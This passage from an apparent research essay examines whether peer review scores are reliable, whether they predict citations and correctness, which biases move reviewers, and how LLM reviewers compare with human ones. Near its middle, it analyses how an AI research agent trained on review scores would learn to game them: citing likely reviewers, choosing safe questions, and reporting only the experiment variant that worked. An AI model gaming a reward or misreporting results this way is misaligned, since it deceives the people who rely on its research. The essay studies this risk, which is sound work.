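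Rastogi and colleagues suggest that judging papers may be a task with "no objectively right answer". Some grant research suggests the same. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, quotes one of Pier's co-authors, who found that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed in how they converted weaknesses into scores.

Expertise doesn't seem to make reviewers agree more, which suggests that ignorance doesn't cause most disagreement. In Norway, reviews by hand-picked specialists showed about 15% more disagreement, although the specialists may have received the most complex applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that expertise made no difference to how often pairs of reviewers agreed that an application deserved funding. They agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer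 applications and 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Effort helped a little in Norway, where in-depth reviews showed about 6% less disagreement.

Different standards therefore probably explain a good deal of the disagreement, though nobody has measured how much. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers score clarity, rigor, significance and originality separately, so the conference can decide how much each counts. That would settle disputes about the weights, but reviewers may still disagree about each criterion. NeurIPS 2014 asked separately whether a paper could have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27, although having only two possible answers tends to lower a correlation. Erosheva and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers agreed no better on originality or methods than on the overall score.

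Averaging more reviews would remove the disagreement if it is mostly noise. But if reviewers have different standards, the average would mainly reflect the tastes of whoever reviewed the paper, and recruiting reviewers from another field could change the reward. Averaging would also hide real disagreement, because a paper that half the reviewers score 9 and half score 3 would earn the same reward as one that everybody scores 6. Some researchers whom Bornmann and colleagues cite think journals should want such disagreement, because an editor who picks a generalist and a specialist gets less agreement but may learn more about the paper.

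## Do review scores predict which research proves right or important?

Reliable scores may still be invalid. To test validity, researchers compare scores with something learned later or independently, usually citations. A few have planted errors in papers and counted how many the reviewers caught.

### Seven years after NeurIPS 2014

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citation counts of the 414 papers that their conference accepted. They used log10(1 + citations) to keep the few papers that collect most citations from dominating the result. The correlation between this measure and the average calibrated review score was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, so review scores barely predicted citations among the accepted papers.

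Answers to two other questions on the review form predicted citations slightly better. Reviewers' answers on whether a paper could have a major impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing explains the correlation with confidence, since it could make reviewers more confident and also bring a paper more readers.

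Cortes and Lawrence then searched for the 1,264 rejected papers and found 680. Other venues had published 427 of these, and the remaining 253 were available only as preprints or other PDFs online. Among the rejected papers they found, review scores did correlate with citations, at 0.22 with a standard error of 0.038. They conclude that reviewing in 2014 was good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. It did miss some good ones, since the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

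### How much the narrow range explains

Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation. This probably also happened with the successful grant applications that Pier and colleagues used.

If selection shrinks the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction u of its original size, a correlation of ρ among all submissions becomes

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

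If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepts the top quarter of submissions, then u, the standard deviation of scores within a group divided by that of all submissions, is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. The correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers then implies about 0.29 for all submissions, which in turn implies 0.15 for accepted papers. The observed correlation for accepted papers was 0.05.

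So the narrow range explains about 0.07 of the 0.17 gap between the two groups. The remaining 0.10 is slightly less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

By the same formula, the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores would fall to about 0.31 among papers that one committee accepted. If the scores of accepted papers barely predict another committee's scores for the same papers, they are unlikely to predict seven years of citations.

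The 0.22 may also be too high. Cortes and Lawrence warn against pooling accepted and rejected papers, because the accepted ones came out earlier and NeurIPS gave them publicity. A weaker version of this problem probably affects the rejected papers too, since those with better scores may have been published elsewhere sooner, and publication itself attracts citations.

It is still plausible that reviewers are better at spotting poor papers than good ones, and this is consistent with the ESA committees' agreement on clear rejects. But the citation data add only weak support.

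### Grant scores and later output

The NIH gives each grant application a percentile score, where 0 is best, and mostly funds applications in order of score. An analysis of 137,215 grants funded from 1980 to 2008 found that better scores went with more publications, citations and patents. Among applicants in the same field and year with similar records and institutions, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten points) went with 15% fewer citations. This suggests that the panels were not just rewarding reputation.

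*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed 102,740 of these grants, all with scores of 20 or better because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. It found that the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only half of these grants, choosing by score, a grant in the top half for later citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% if the choice were random. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

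The two analyses found an effect of about the same size, although they sound contradictory. The average grant in the full dataset led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before any adjustment for the applicant's record, a score one standard deviation worse went with 19% fewer citations, or about 54. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of roughly 0.09, so the score explains just under 1% of the variation in citations. An effect this small is clear in a dataset of more than 100,000 grants, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two of them.

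The grant data also complicate Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion, because they show nearly the reverse of the NeurIPS result. Scores predicted citations best at the very top. Fang and colleagues found that grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but found no such difference between neighboring scores from 3 to 20. The original analysis found no evidence that panels screened out work that would attract few citations, beyond what an applicant's record already predicted.

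Both grant analyses include only funded applications, though, so the worst ones are missing, and nobody knows what those would have produced.

The NeurIPS and NIH results both suggest that reviewers can't reliably rank competent work. This limitation would matter more as an agent improved during training. Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could identify the top 20% of applications and choose among them by lottery.

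### Early citations against venue

In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) asked whether a reader looking for important papers should rely on where a paper appeared or on how many citations it collected soon afterwards. Among 3,710 papers from 2016 in the ACL Anthology, a library of research on language processing, citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2019. Appearing at the field's main conference had a correlation of only 0.07 with citations in 2019.

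Early citations predicted later ones almost as well among about a million biomedical papers, with a correlation of 0.82. Biomedical papers with at least 20 citations in the year after publication averaged 56 citations in their fourth year, compared with 30 for papers in *Science* and 28 for papers in *Nature*. There were 21,329 of these highly cited papers, compared with 1,732 papers in *Science*.

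This is a harsh test of peer review. Venue is a yes-or-no variable that ignores differences in score, and most of the "no" papers were probably never submitted to the venue. The test also favors early citations, because whatever attracts citations in the first year, such as a famous author or a fashionable topic, will probably attract them in the fourth. Early citations may therefore predict later citations well even if they don't measure worth well. They accumulate too slowly to serve as a reward, but a developer could use them to check a judge.

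### What citations leave out

Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge that citations miss a paper's effects on industry, public policy and education. According to Church and colleagues, citations also tend to favor work that helps other people make progress, such as datasets, software tools, surveys and textbooks. Difficult equations can reduce citations, and the last paper on a topic gets none, by definition. Some authors buy citations.

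Bad research can also be influential. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to a suspected paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless studies for paying authors. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers. Counting patents, as the original NIH analysis did, therefore does not reliably separate good research from bad.

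A weak correlation with citations could mean that reviewers judge badly, or that they judge something citations don't measure, such as whether a proof is correct. NeurIPS reviewers had some reason to leave future influence out of the main score, because they answered a separate question about impact. Telling these explanations apart requires a test on papers with known flaws.

### Planted errors

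In the largest such test, described in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review.

| Test paper | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
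|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Second | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Third | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

Training reviewers helped only slightly. In the first paper they reviewed after training, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 for untrained reviewers. Six months later, there was no longer evidence of a benefit.

An earlier experiment at the same journal planted eight errors in a paper, and 221 reviewers each commented on two of them on average. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or making reviewers sign their reports, did not change how many errors they found.

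These counts probably understate what reviewers notice. A reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking for flaws. One reviewer whom the *BMJ* had tested without their knowledge wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws and stopped there, but had offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list.

Reviewers seem to judge papers better than they find errors. In the training trial, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, even though they had found less than a quarter of the major errors. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, which means that the way the researchers assigned patients to treatments could have skewed the result. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with less than 40% of the others.

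But none of the reviewers received the same papers without the errors. Reviewers for a selective journal reject many papers anyway, so the 76% doesn't show how much the errors influenced them. A reward teaches an agent to avoid an error only if a paper scores lower with the error than without it.

Several reviewers should find more errors than one. If each finds a given error 30% of the time, independently of the others, three reviewers have a 66% chance that at least one of them will find it (1 − 0.7³). In practice the figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors concerning the context of a study. Errors that reviewers tend to miss are the kind that Bowkis and colleagues expect to remain after training. (Researchers have since given language models papers with planted errors too.)

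### Errors in papers that passed

The *BMJ* tests are old and concern medical research. For machine learning, the best evidence comes from checking accepted papers for errors. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 over 2,500 papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). One model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations or invalid steps in a proof, and a second pass removed false alarms. The checker did not assess novelty, importance or style.

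It flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. Most were minor, such as a reference to the wrong equation. But in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers, it flagged a mistake that could affect the results or mislead readers. One ICLR paper overstated the size of a dataset by a factor of 100.

Bianchi and colleagues checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. When they planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, the checker found 60%. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 = 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the 316 came only from papers with a potentially serious mistake, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

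The average at NeurIPS rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The increase also appears in the first ten pages alone, so longer appendices don't fully explain it.

Invented references are easier to verify, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and published a list of 100 confirmed invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 53 affected papers in that list, about 1% of those accepted. This is probably too low, since GPTZero reports finding hundreds of invented references. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two references that were likely invented, a definition that includes real titles with substantially wrong author lists.

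Invented references are a recent problem and are not confined to machine learning. In an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three computer-science conferences, the share with at least one potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025 (Nature, 2026). Lin (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机*, interviewed Maxim Topaz, who led an audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers. His team found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

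An invented reference doesn't make the research wrong. NeurIPS told Fortune (2026) that authors may, for example, have given a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the citation. But these references show that reviewers often skip even simple checks. Russinovich and colleagues' software checks a paper's references for about four cents.

Errors in accepted papers also can't show whether reviewers prefer correct work unless we compare them with errors in rejected papers. If rejected papers contain twice as many serious mistakes, reviewing helps select correct work even though it misses some errors, but if they contain the same number, we can learn little about correctness from review scores.

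### A better yardstick

ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones, so researchers could run a checker like Bianchi and colleagues' on both groups and compare the number of serious mistakes in each paper with its review scores. This would be an inexpensive way to test whether scores track correctness, but a checker given only the manuscript can't detect that an experiment never happened or that its result won't hold up elsewhere.

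A stronger test would have independent teams rerun the code and repeat the main experiments for a random sample of accepted and rejected submissions, without seeing the review scores. Importance needs a separate measure. Specialists could compare pairs of ten-year-old papers on the same question, with citation counts and venues hidden, and judge which did more for later work. They would recognize the famous papers, and their answers would still be opinions, but unlike the original reviewers, they would know how the research turned out.

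Either test would need around 400 papers to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero, because the standard error of a small correlation is about 1/√n. Replicating that many papers would be very expensive, which helps explain why researchers keep using citations instead.

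## What besides merit moves human reviewers?

Citations and planted errors show how loosely review scores follow quality, but not what else affects them. To find that out, researchers change one detail of a paper, such as the author's name, without changing the research. Reviewers are biased by that detail if they generally score the paper differently after the change.

### The author's name

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested how an author's prestige affects peer review. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The copies they received showed Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

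| Name on the manuscript | Reviews | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

The invitations to these reviewers named no author, so the name couldn't affect who agreed to review. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also thought the data supported the conclusions better, although everyone saw the same data. In another group, the invitation named Inoua. The people who accepted it gave milder reviews, and Inoua's disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant.

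In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of kinds of prestige more ordinary than a Nobel Prize at a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into a group that could see authors' names and affiliations and a group that couldn't, and assigned each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group. They then used the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and examined what else predicted a positive score from the reviewers who could see who wrote the paper.

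Having a famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive score by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. The company effect would raise a 25% chance of a positive score to 41%. For papers with a female author the multiplier was 0.78, which was not statistically significant. It became significant when Tomkins and colleagues pooled it with earlier studies, but some of those were not experiments.

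These multipliers may be too high. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) shows that this kind of test can find a nonexistent bias half the time or more, even when it is designed to do so less than 5% of the time. Quality was measured by averaging the scores of two reviewers who couldn't see the names, but those scores correlated at only 0.38, so the average is an imprecise measure. If companies like Google submit papers that are better in ways these two reviewers missed, the difference will look like an effect of the company's name. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem because all their reviewers read the same paper.

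An older experiment at the *American Economic Review* found no clear advantage for top institutions. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to reviewers who did or didn't know who the authors were. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way, and those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. The evidence that personal fame helps is more consistent. Reviewers for an orthopedics journal judged a fabricated paper significantly more favorably when they saw that its supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons.

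In a randomized trial, John et al. (2019), in *The impact of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, found that telling reviewers about authors' conflicts of interest had no effect on the ratings they gave.

### What double-blind review removes

In double-blind review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. ICLR adopted it in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) compared scores for 5,027 papers from before and after the change. The most prestigious authors' scores fell significantly. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 71 computer-science conferences and found that newcomers wrote a smaller share of the papers at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names. Neither comparison was randomized, so other differences between years or conferences may have contributed.

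Reviewers can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous paper, particularly if the authors have already posted it online. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified authors 40% to 50% of the time, and 80% of the time for people with at least 100 earlier papers.

Even perfect anonymity would only remove biases about who the authors are. Reviewers would still see the results, the references and the topic.

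### Results that reviewers like

Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) wrote two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, identical except for the main finding, which was a difference between the treatments in one and no difference in the other. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) reports that 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals each assessed one version, and that those who received the positive version were significantly more likely to recommend it.

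The two versions also contained the same planted errors, but reviewers found about half as many in the positive version (an average of 0.41, against 0.85 in the version with no difference), according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the positive version's methods higher (8.24 against 7.53), although the methods sections were identical.

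Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, found that reviewers also favored results that agreed with their own views. He sent versions of a fictitious paper to 75 reviewers for a journal of behavioral psychology, and 67 replied. The paper asked whether rewarding children for an activity makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviorists mostly denied this, so Mahoney assumed the reviewers did too. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average recommendation was 3.2 when the data supported the behaviorist view and 1.8 when the data contradicted it. Average ratings of the methods, which were identical, were 4.2 and 2.4 respectively.

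The paper also contained an accidental error. It described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 25% of the reviewers who read agreeable results noticed, compared with 71% of those who read disagreeable ones. (These groups were small, at 12 and 14 people.)

Other reviewers saw the introduction and methods but no results, and their average recommendation was 3.4. That is about the same as for agreeable results, which suggests that reviewers mainly punished results they disliked. Ambiguous results scored worst, with averages of 0.5 and 1.4, and a discussion section that interpreted them in the behaviorists' favor didn't clearly help.

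Later evidence suggests a weaker preference for positive results. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real submissions to *JAMA*, a general medical journal. After adjustment for study quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for others, but the 95% interval of 0.87 to 1.96 is compatible with either no bias or a large one. Researchers may submit null results to such a journal only when the study is unusually strong, which would hide some of the bias. A more recent field experiment in psychology, described in Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results?*, found a preference for significant results, but not a huge one.

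### Citing the reviewer, and hiding a rejection

Authors sometimes cite people who might review their paper, hoping for a kinder review. In *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works at two double-blind conferences, ICML 2020 and the 2021 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC). They couldn't change the papers' references, so they compared cited and uncited reviewers of the same paper. They adjusted for each reviewer's expertise, seniority and interest in the paper, and looked for cases where a reviewer had justifiably complained about a missing citation.

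At EC, citing a reviewer's work was associated with a score from that reviewer 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, which used a six-point scale, the estimate was 0.16 points in the main analysis and 0.42 in a much smaller one that matched similar reviewers. An extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11% on average, so 0.23 points would move it up by roughly 2.5%.

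This was an observational study, and the cited reviewers may have been more lenient for some other reason. Earlier studies gave mixed results. But many authors evidently think extra citations help. In a survey that Stelmakh and colleagues cite, over 40% of respondents said they would add unnecessary references to a submission if the journal was known for asking for them.

Some journals also let authors suggest reviewers. At one of these, *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, the suggested reviewers tended to be more favorable than those whom editors picked, according to *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?*

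Knowing that a paper was previously rejected can also lower reviewers' scores. In *Prior and Prejudice* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked 133 people, mostly graduate students, to review 19 machine-learning papers. A random half saw a note on the first page saying that NeurIPS had rejected the paper. Their scores averaged 0.78 points lower than the other half's on a ten-point scale (95% interval 0.24 to 1.30). More experienced reviewers may react differently, but about 35% of ICML's reviewers that year were fairly junior.

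A previous rejection is evidence about a paper, since committees agree more often than they would by chance. But a reviewer who relies on it partly copies the first committee's judgment, including its mistakes, so the second review adds less information.

### Equations and new ideas

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. One of the two, chosen at random, had an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. People rated the research 4.7 points higher on a 100-point scale when its abstract included the meaningless equation.

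The effect of the nonsense equations was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and −1.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, among those with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The participants were also online workers who spent about five minutes on the task, so the experiment gives little reason to think that such equations would impress machine-learning reviewers. It didn't test relevant-looking mathematics that adds nothing to a paper, which would be harder to spot.

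The largest effect in a blinded process is a penalty for novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) had 142 medical researchers score 150 short research proposals from 1 to 10, with about 14 scoring each proposal. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of possible pairs of its standard keywords that had never appeared together in the published literature. Other things being equal, the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one.

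Most of the penalty for novelty fell on the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the least novel, a little more novelty raised the score. Boudreau and colleagues randomized who scored which proposal, but they couldn't randomize novelty, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may really have worse prospects.

Reviewers may be less cautious about novelty in finished papers than in proposals. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which covers 49 journals, found no strong link between novelty and reviewers' recommendations. In physics, reviewers favored papers that were both novel and conventional. One possible explanation is that reviewers of a finished paper can see evidence that its unusual idea worked.

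In the proposal experiment, evaluators whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because they noticed more problems. Reviewers cited by a paper are likely to work close to its topic, so if the estimate of citation bias didn't fully adjust for expertise, the real benefit of citing them could be larger than 0.23 points.

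### What an author can change

For a conference, prestige biases may be the worst of these, because they are unfair to people who can do nothing about them. A developer who uses the scores as a reward has more reason to worry about features the author controls.

| Feature | Can the author change it? | Estimated effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous author | No | 23% recommended rejection, against 48% with no name (Huber and colleagues) | Randomized, one paper |
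| Top university or company | No | Odds of a positive score × 1.58 or × 2.10 (Tomkins and colleagues) | Randomized, but disputed analysis |
| Known earlier rejection | Sometimes, by not mentioning it | −0.78 out of 10 (*Prior and Prejudice*) | Randomized, novice reviewers |
| Positive result | Yes | Half as many errors found (Emerson and colleagues) | Randomized, one paper; weaker effects elsewhere |
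| Result that fits the reviewer's views | Yes | +1.4 on a scale from 0 to 6 (Mahoney) | Randomized, small groups |
| Citation of the reviewer | Yes | +0.23 out of 5 at EC (*Cite-seeing and Reviewing*) | Observational |
| Irrelevant equation | Yes | +4.7 out of 100, but none among people with technical degrees (Eriksson) | Randomized, not real reviewers |
| Very novel topic | Yes, by avoiding it | −2.67 out of 10, from least to most novel (Boudreau and colleagues) | Observational; little effect at journals |

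Group relative policy optimization compares attempts only within a group, so a famous lab's name on every paper doesn't affect training. But if three of eight papers cite the reviewer, only those three get a bonus, and training makes such citations more common.

Even a small bonus for citing a reviewer is enough to teach an agent to do it. Suppose that scores for equally good papers have a standard deviation of one point, and that half of an agent's papers cite their reviewer. After 1,000 papers with one review each, the half with citations would be ahead by about 0.23 points, with a standard error of about 0.06. A human author who writes three papers a year wouldn't notice this advantage, but a training algorithm would reinforce it. The agent wouldn't need to know who its reviewers were. If a developer hired the same 50 specialists to score everything, papers that happened to cite them would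 score higher, and the agent would learn to cite them more often.

These changes also take less effort than doing better research. Adding a reference takes seconds. An agent can get more positive results by picking safe questions, or by running many variants of an experiment and reporting the one that worked. If reviewers check positive results less carefully for errors, as they did in Emerson's experiment, the agent also has less incentive to avoid errors.

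Double-blind review does little to reduce these biases, because it hides only the features that an agent can't change. Stelmakh and colleagues found citation bias at ICML and EC when both were double-blind, and Mahoney's reviewers and Boudreau's evaluators didn't know the authors' names either.

Prestige could still affect training indirectly if a developer trains an LLM reviewer on old scores from a conference where reviewers knew who the authors were. The LLM reviewer could learn to favor features common in famous labs' papers, such as very large experiments, and an agent can imitate many of those features without a famous lab's name on its paper. The LLM reviewer may also add biases of its own, and the people who check its reviews may add a bias toward length, since human raters tend to prefer longer reviews.

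Most of these experiments took place in medicine, psychology or economics, so the effects may differ in size in machine learning. A developer with a panel of paid reviewers could measure them directly by giving some reviewers a paper with a positive result, an extra citation or an unnecessary equation, and giving others the same paper without it.

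## Do language models raise the same points as human reviewers?

A developer who can't get thousands of human reviews a week will probably use an LLM reviewer instead. Reviews have no reference answer, so researchers have often tested LLM reviewers by comparing their criticisms with those of people who reviewed the same paper. The usual measure is comment overlap, the share of points in one review that also appear in another review of the same paper.

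### Measuring overlap

An LLM reads each review and lists its separate criticisms. It then compares the lists from two reviews and pairs the points that mean the same thing, even if the wording differs. The last step is a division:

overlap of A with B = (points in A that match a point in B) / (all points in A)

The overlap between two reviews depends on whose points are being counted. Suppose one review makes 4 points, another makes 10, and they share 3. Then 75% of the short review's points appear in the long one, but only 30% of the long review's points appear in the short one. A reviewer who raises only a few obvious problems will find most of them in the other review, but will miss most of the other review's points.

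The measured overlap also depends on what counts as a match. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, separate the target of a criticism from the criticism itself. If one reviewer complains that Figure 2 has no error bars and another that its colors are hard to tell apart, they share a target but not a criticism. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, counts a match only if both reviewers state the same problem with the same part of the paper. By that rule, reviews of the same ICLR 2026 paper overlapped by 12.0% on average, even though Gusev divides by the shorter list, which raises the figure. A study with a looser rule found 35% at earlier ICLR conferences. Because the methods differ, only comparisons within a study mean much.

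### GPT-4 and 4,805 papers

That looser rule comes from the first large study, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; published in *NEJM AI* in 2024). They had OpenAI's GPT-4 review 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, and compared its criticisms with about 15,000 human reviews. GPT-4 received only the first 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each paper, about half of an average Nature-family paper, and couldn't see the figures.

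GPT-4 also matched the points, rating the similarity of each pair from 5 to 10. Liang and colleagues kept the pairs rated 7 or higher. When people checked 12,035 pairs, 78% of the pipeline's matches were correct, and the pipeline had found 88% of the true matches.

| | Nature-family journals | ICLR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's points that a given human reviewer also raised | 30.85% | 39.23% |
| One human's points that another human also raised | 28.58% | 35.25% |
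| GPT-4's points that at least one human raised | 57.55% | 77.18% |
| GPT-4's points that match a human review of a different paper | 0.43% | 3.91% |

When comparing two human reviewers, Liang and colleagues counted only as many of the first reviewer's points as GPT-4 had made about the same paper. Four people also compared reviews of 400 Nature-family papers without using the pipeline. They found an overlap of 28% between GPT-4 and human reviewers, and 25% between human reviewers. The GPT-4 and human overlaps were also close for 666 submissions to the biology journal *eLife*.

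The last row of the table is a control. GPT-4 could have scored well by making the same vague criticisms of every paper, so Liang and colleagues shuffled its reviews among papers from the same journal and subject area or, for ICLR, the same year. The overlap almost vanished, so generic criticisms explain little of the original overlap.

It doesn't rule out that GPT-4 is filling in a template with each paper's details. GPT-4 might ask every author for more datasets, but "Test this protein model on more datasets" could still match a human's complaint about the protein paper and wouldn't match a complaint about a speech paper. Such requests match easily because at least one human reviewer often wants more datasets too.

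GPT-4 was more likely to raise a point if several human reviewers had made it. It raised 11% of the points that only one Nature-family reviewer had made, 21% of those that two had made, and 32% of those that three or more had made. At ICLR, its overlap with human reviewers was also higher for rejected papers (47%) than for those accepted for a talk (31%). Overlap between two humans followed the same pattern, at 44% and 24%. (The preprint's abstract gives GPT-4's overlap on rejected papers as 43.80%, which is the human figure in its results.) This fits the evidence from the ESA experiment that reviewers agree more about bad papers than about good ones.

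Liang and colleagues also asked 308 researchers at 110 US institutions to upload a paper of their own and rate GPT-4's feedback on it. Of these, 57.4% found the feedback helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more helpful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. However, about half of that 82.4% rated it below feedback from many human reviewers. Overall, 59% rated it below feedback from many or most human reviewers, and 20% rated it above. About two thirds found it less specific than human feedback. The participants had volunteered to try the system, so they may have viewed it more favorably than researchers in general would.

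### Matching a second human is a low bar

A 31% overlap with a human reviewer means that more than two thirds of a model's points don't appear in that person's review. This matches the overlap between two humans only because that overlap is also low, so a model can match the human rate and still miss what the best reviewer noticed. Gusev cites a 1990 study in which two reviewers usually had no critical point in common. Kim and colleagues found that a second human raised 25.8% of a reviewer's points about Nature-family papers, and one AI reviewer raised 27.1%.

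Scoring a model by its overlap with human reviews also assumes that those reviews are correct and complete. A point that no human raised counts against the model, even if it is right. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26% of the AI reviewers' points had no human counterpart, and specialists judged 81.8% of those correct. The model also gets credit for repeating a human reviewer's mistake. Since *BMJ* reviewers found only about a third of the major errors planted in test papers, a model that perfectly reproduced one reviewer's points would miss most of them.

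Overlap is even easier to find if a match only requires criticizing the same part of the paper. Three AI reviewers together criticized 83.0% of the parts that human reviewers had criticized, but made only 46.3% of the human reviewers' specific criticisms.

### Longer lists find more

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, August 2026) compared GPT-5 and two open models with human reviewers on 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 papers from *Nature Communications*. It used the manuscripts that the reviewers had seen, because a revised version may already have fixed the problems they raised.

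One study pooled the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed for each paper and measured the share that one more review recovered. GPT-5 recovered 52% at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*. A held-out human review recovered 27% and 14%, respectively, of the weaknesses listed by the other reviewers.

GPT-5 did about twice as well as a human on this measure, but its reviews contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. To correct for this, Fichtl and colleagues cut each review down to the average number of weaknesses listed by that paper's human reviewers, and averaged the results over every possible selection of that many weaknesses. After this correction, GPT-5 did about as well as the human reviewers.

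This correction may be too harsh, because it uses a random third of GPT-5's list rather than the third GPT-5 would have chosen as most important. Kim and colleagues limited their AI reviewers to five points per paper. The AI reviewers made 4.2 points on average and human reviewers made 8.8, yet one AI reviewer covered as much of a human's review as a second human did. But these AI reviewers could also search the web and read the papers' code, advantages that GPT-5 lacked in Fichtl and colleagues' test.

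Fichtl and colleagues also sorted the human reviewers' concerns by seriousness. GPT-5 raised 46% of the essential concerns, 34% of the recommended changes and 12% of the minor concerns, so its overlap with human reviewers doesn't come mainly from trivial points.

Language models write more of the reviews in the human baseline than they did at the time of Liang and colleagues' study. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from an AI-text detector that classed 21% of all ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. When GPT-5 raises the same point as a "human" review from that conference, the point in the review may have come from another language model.

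### Different priorities

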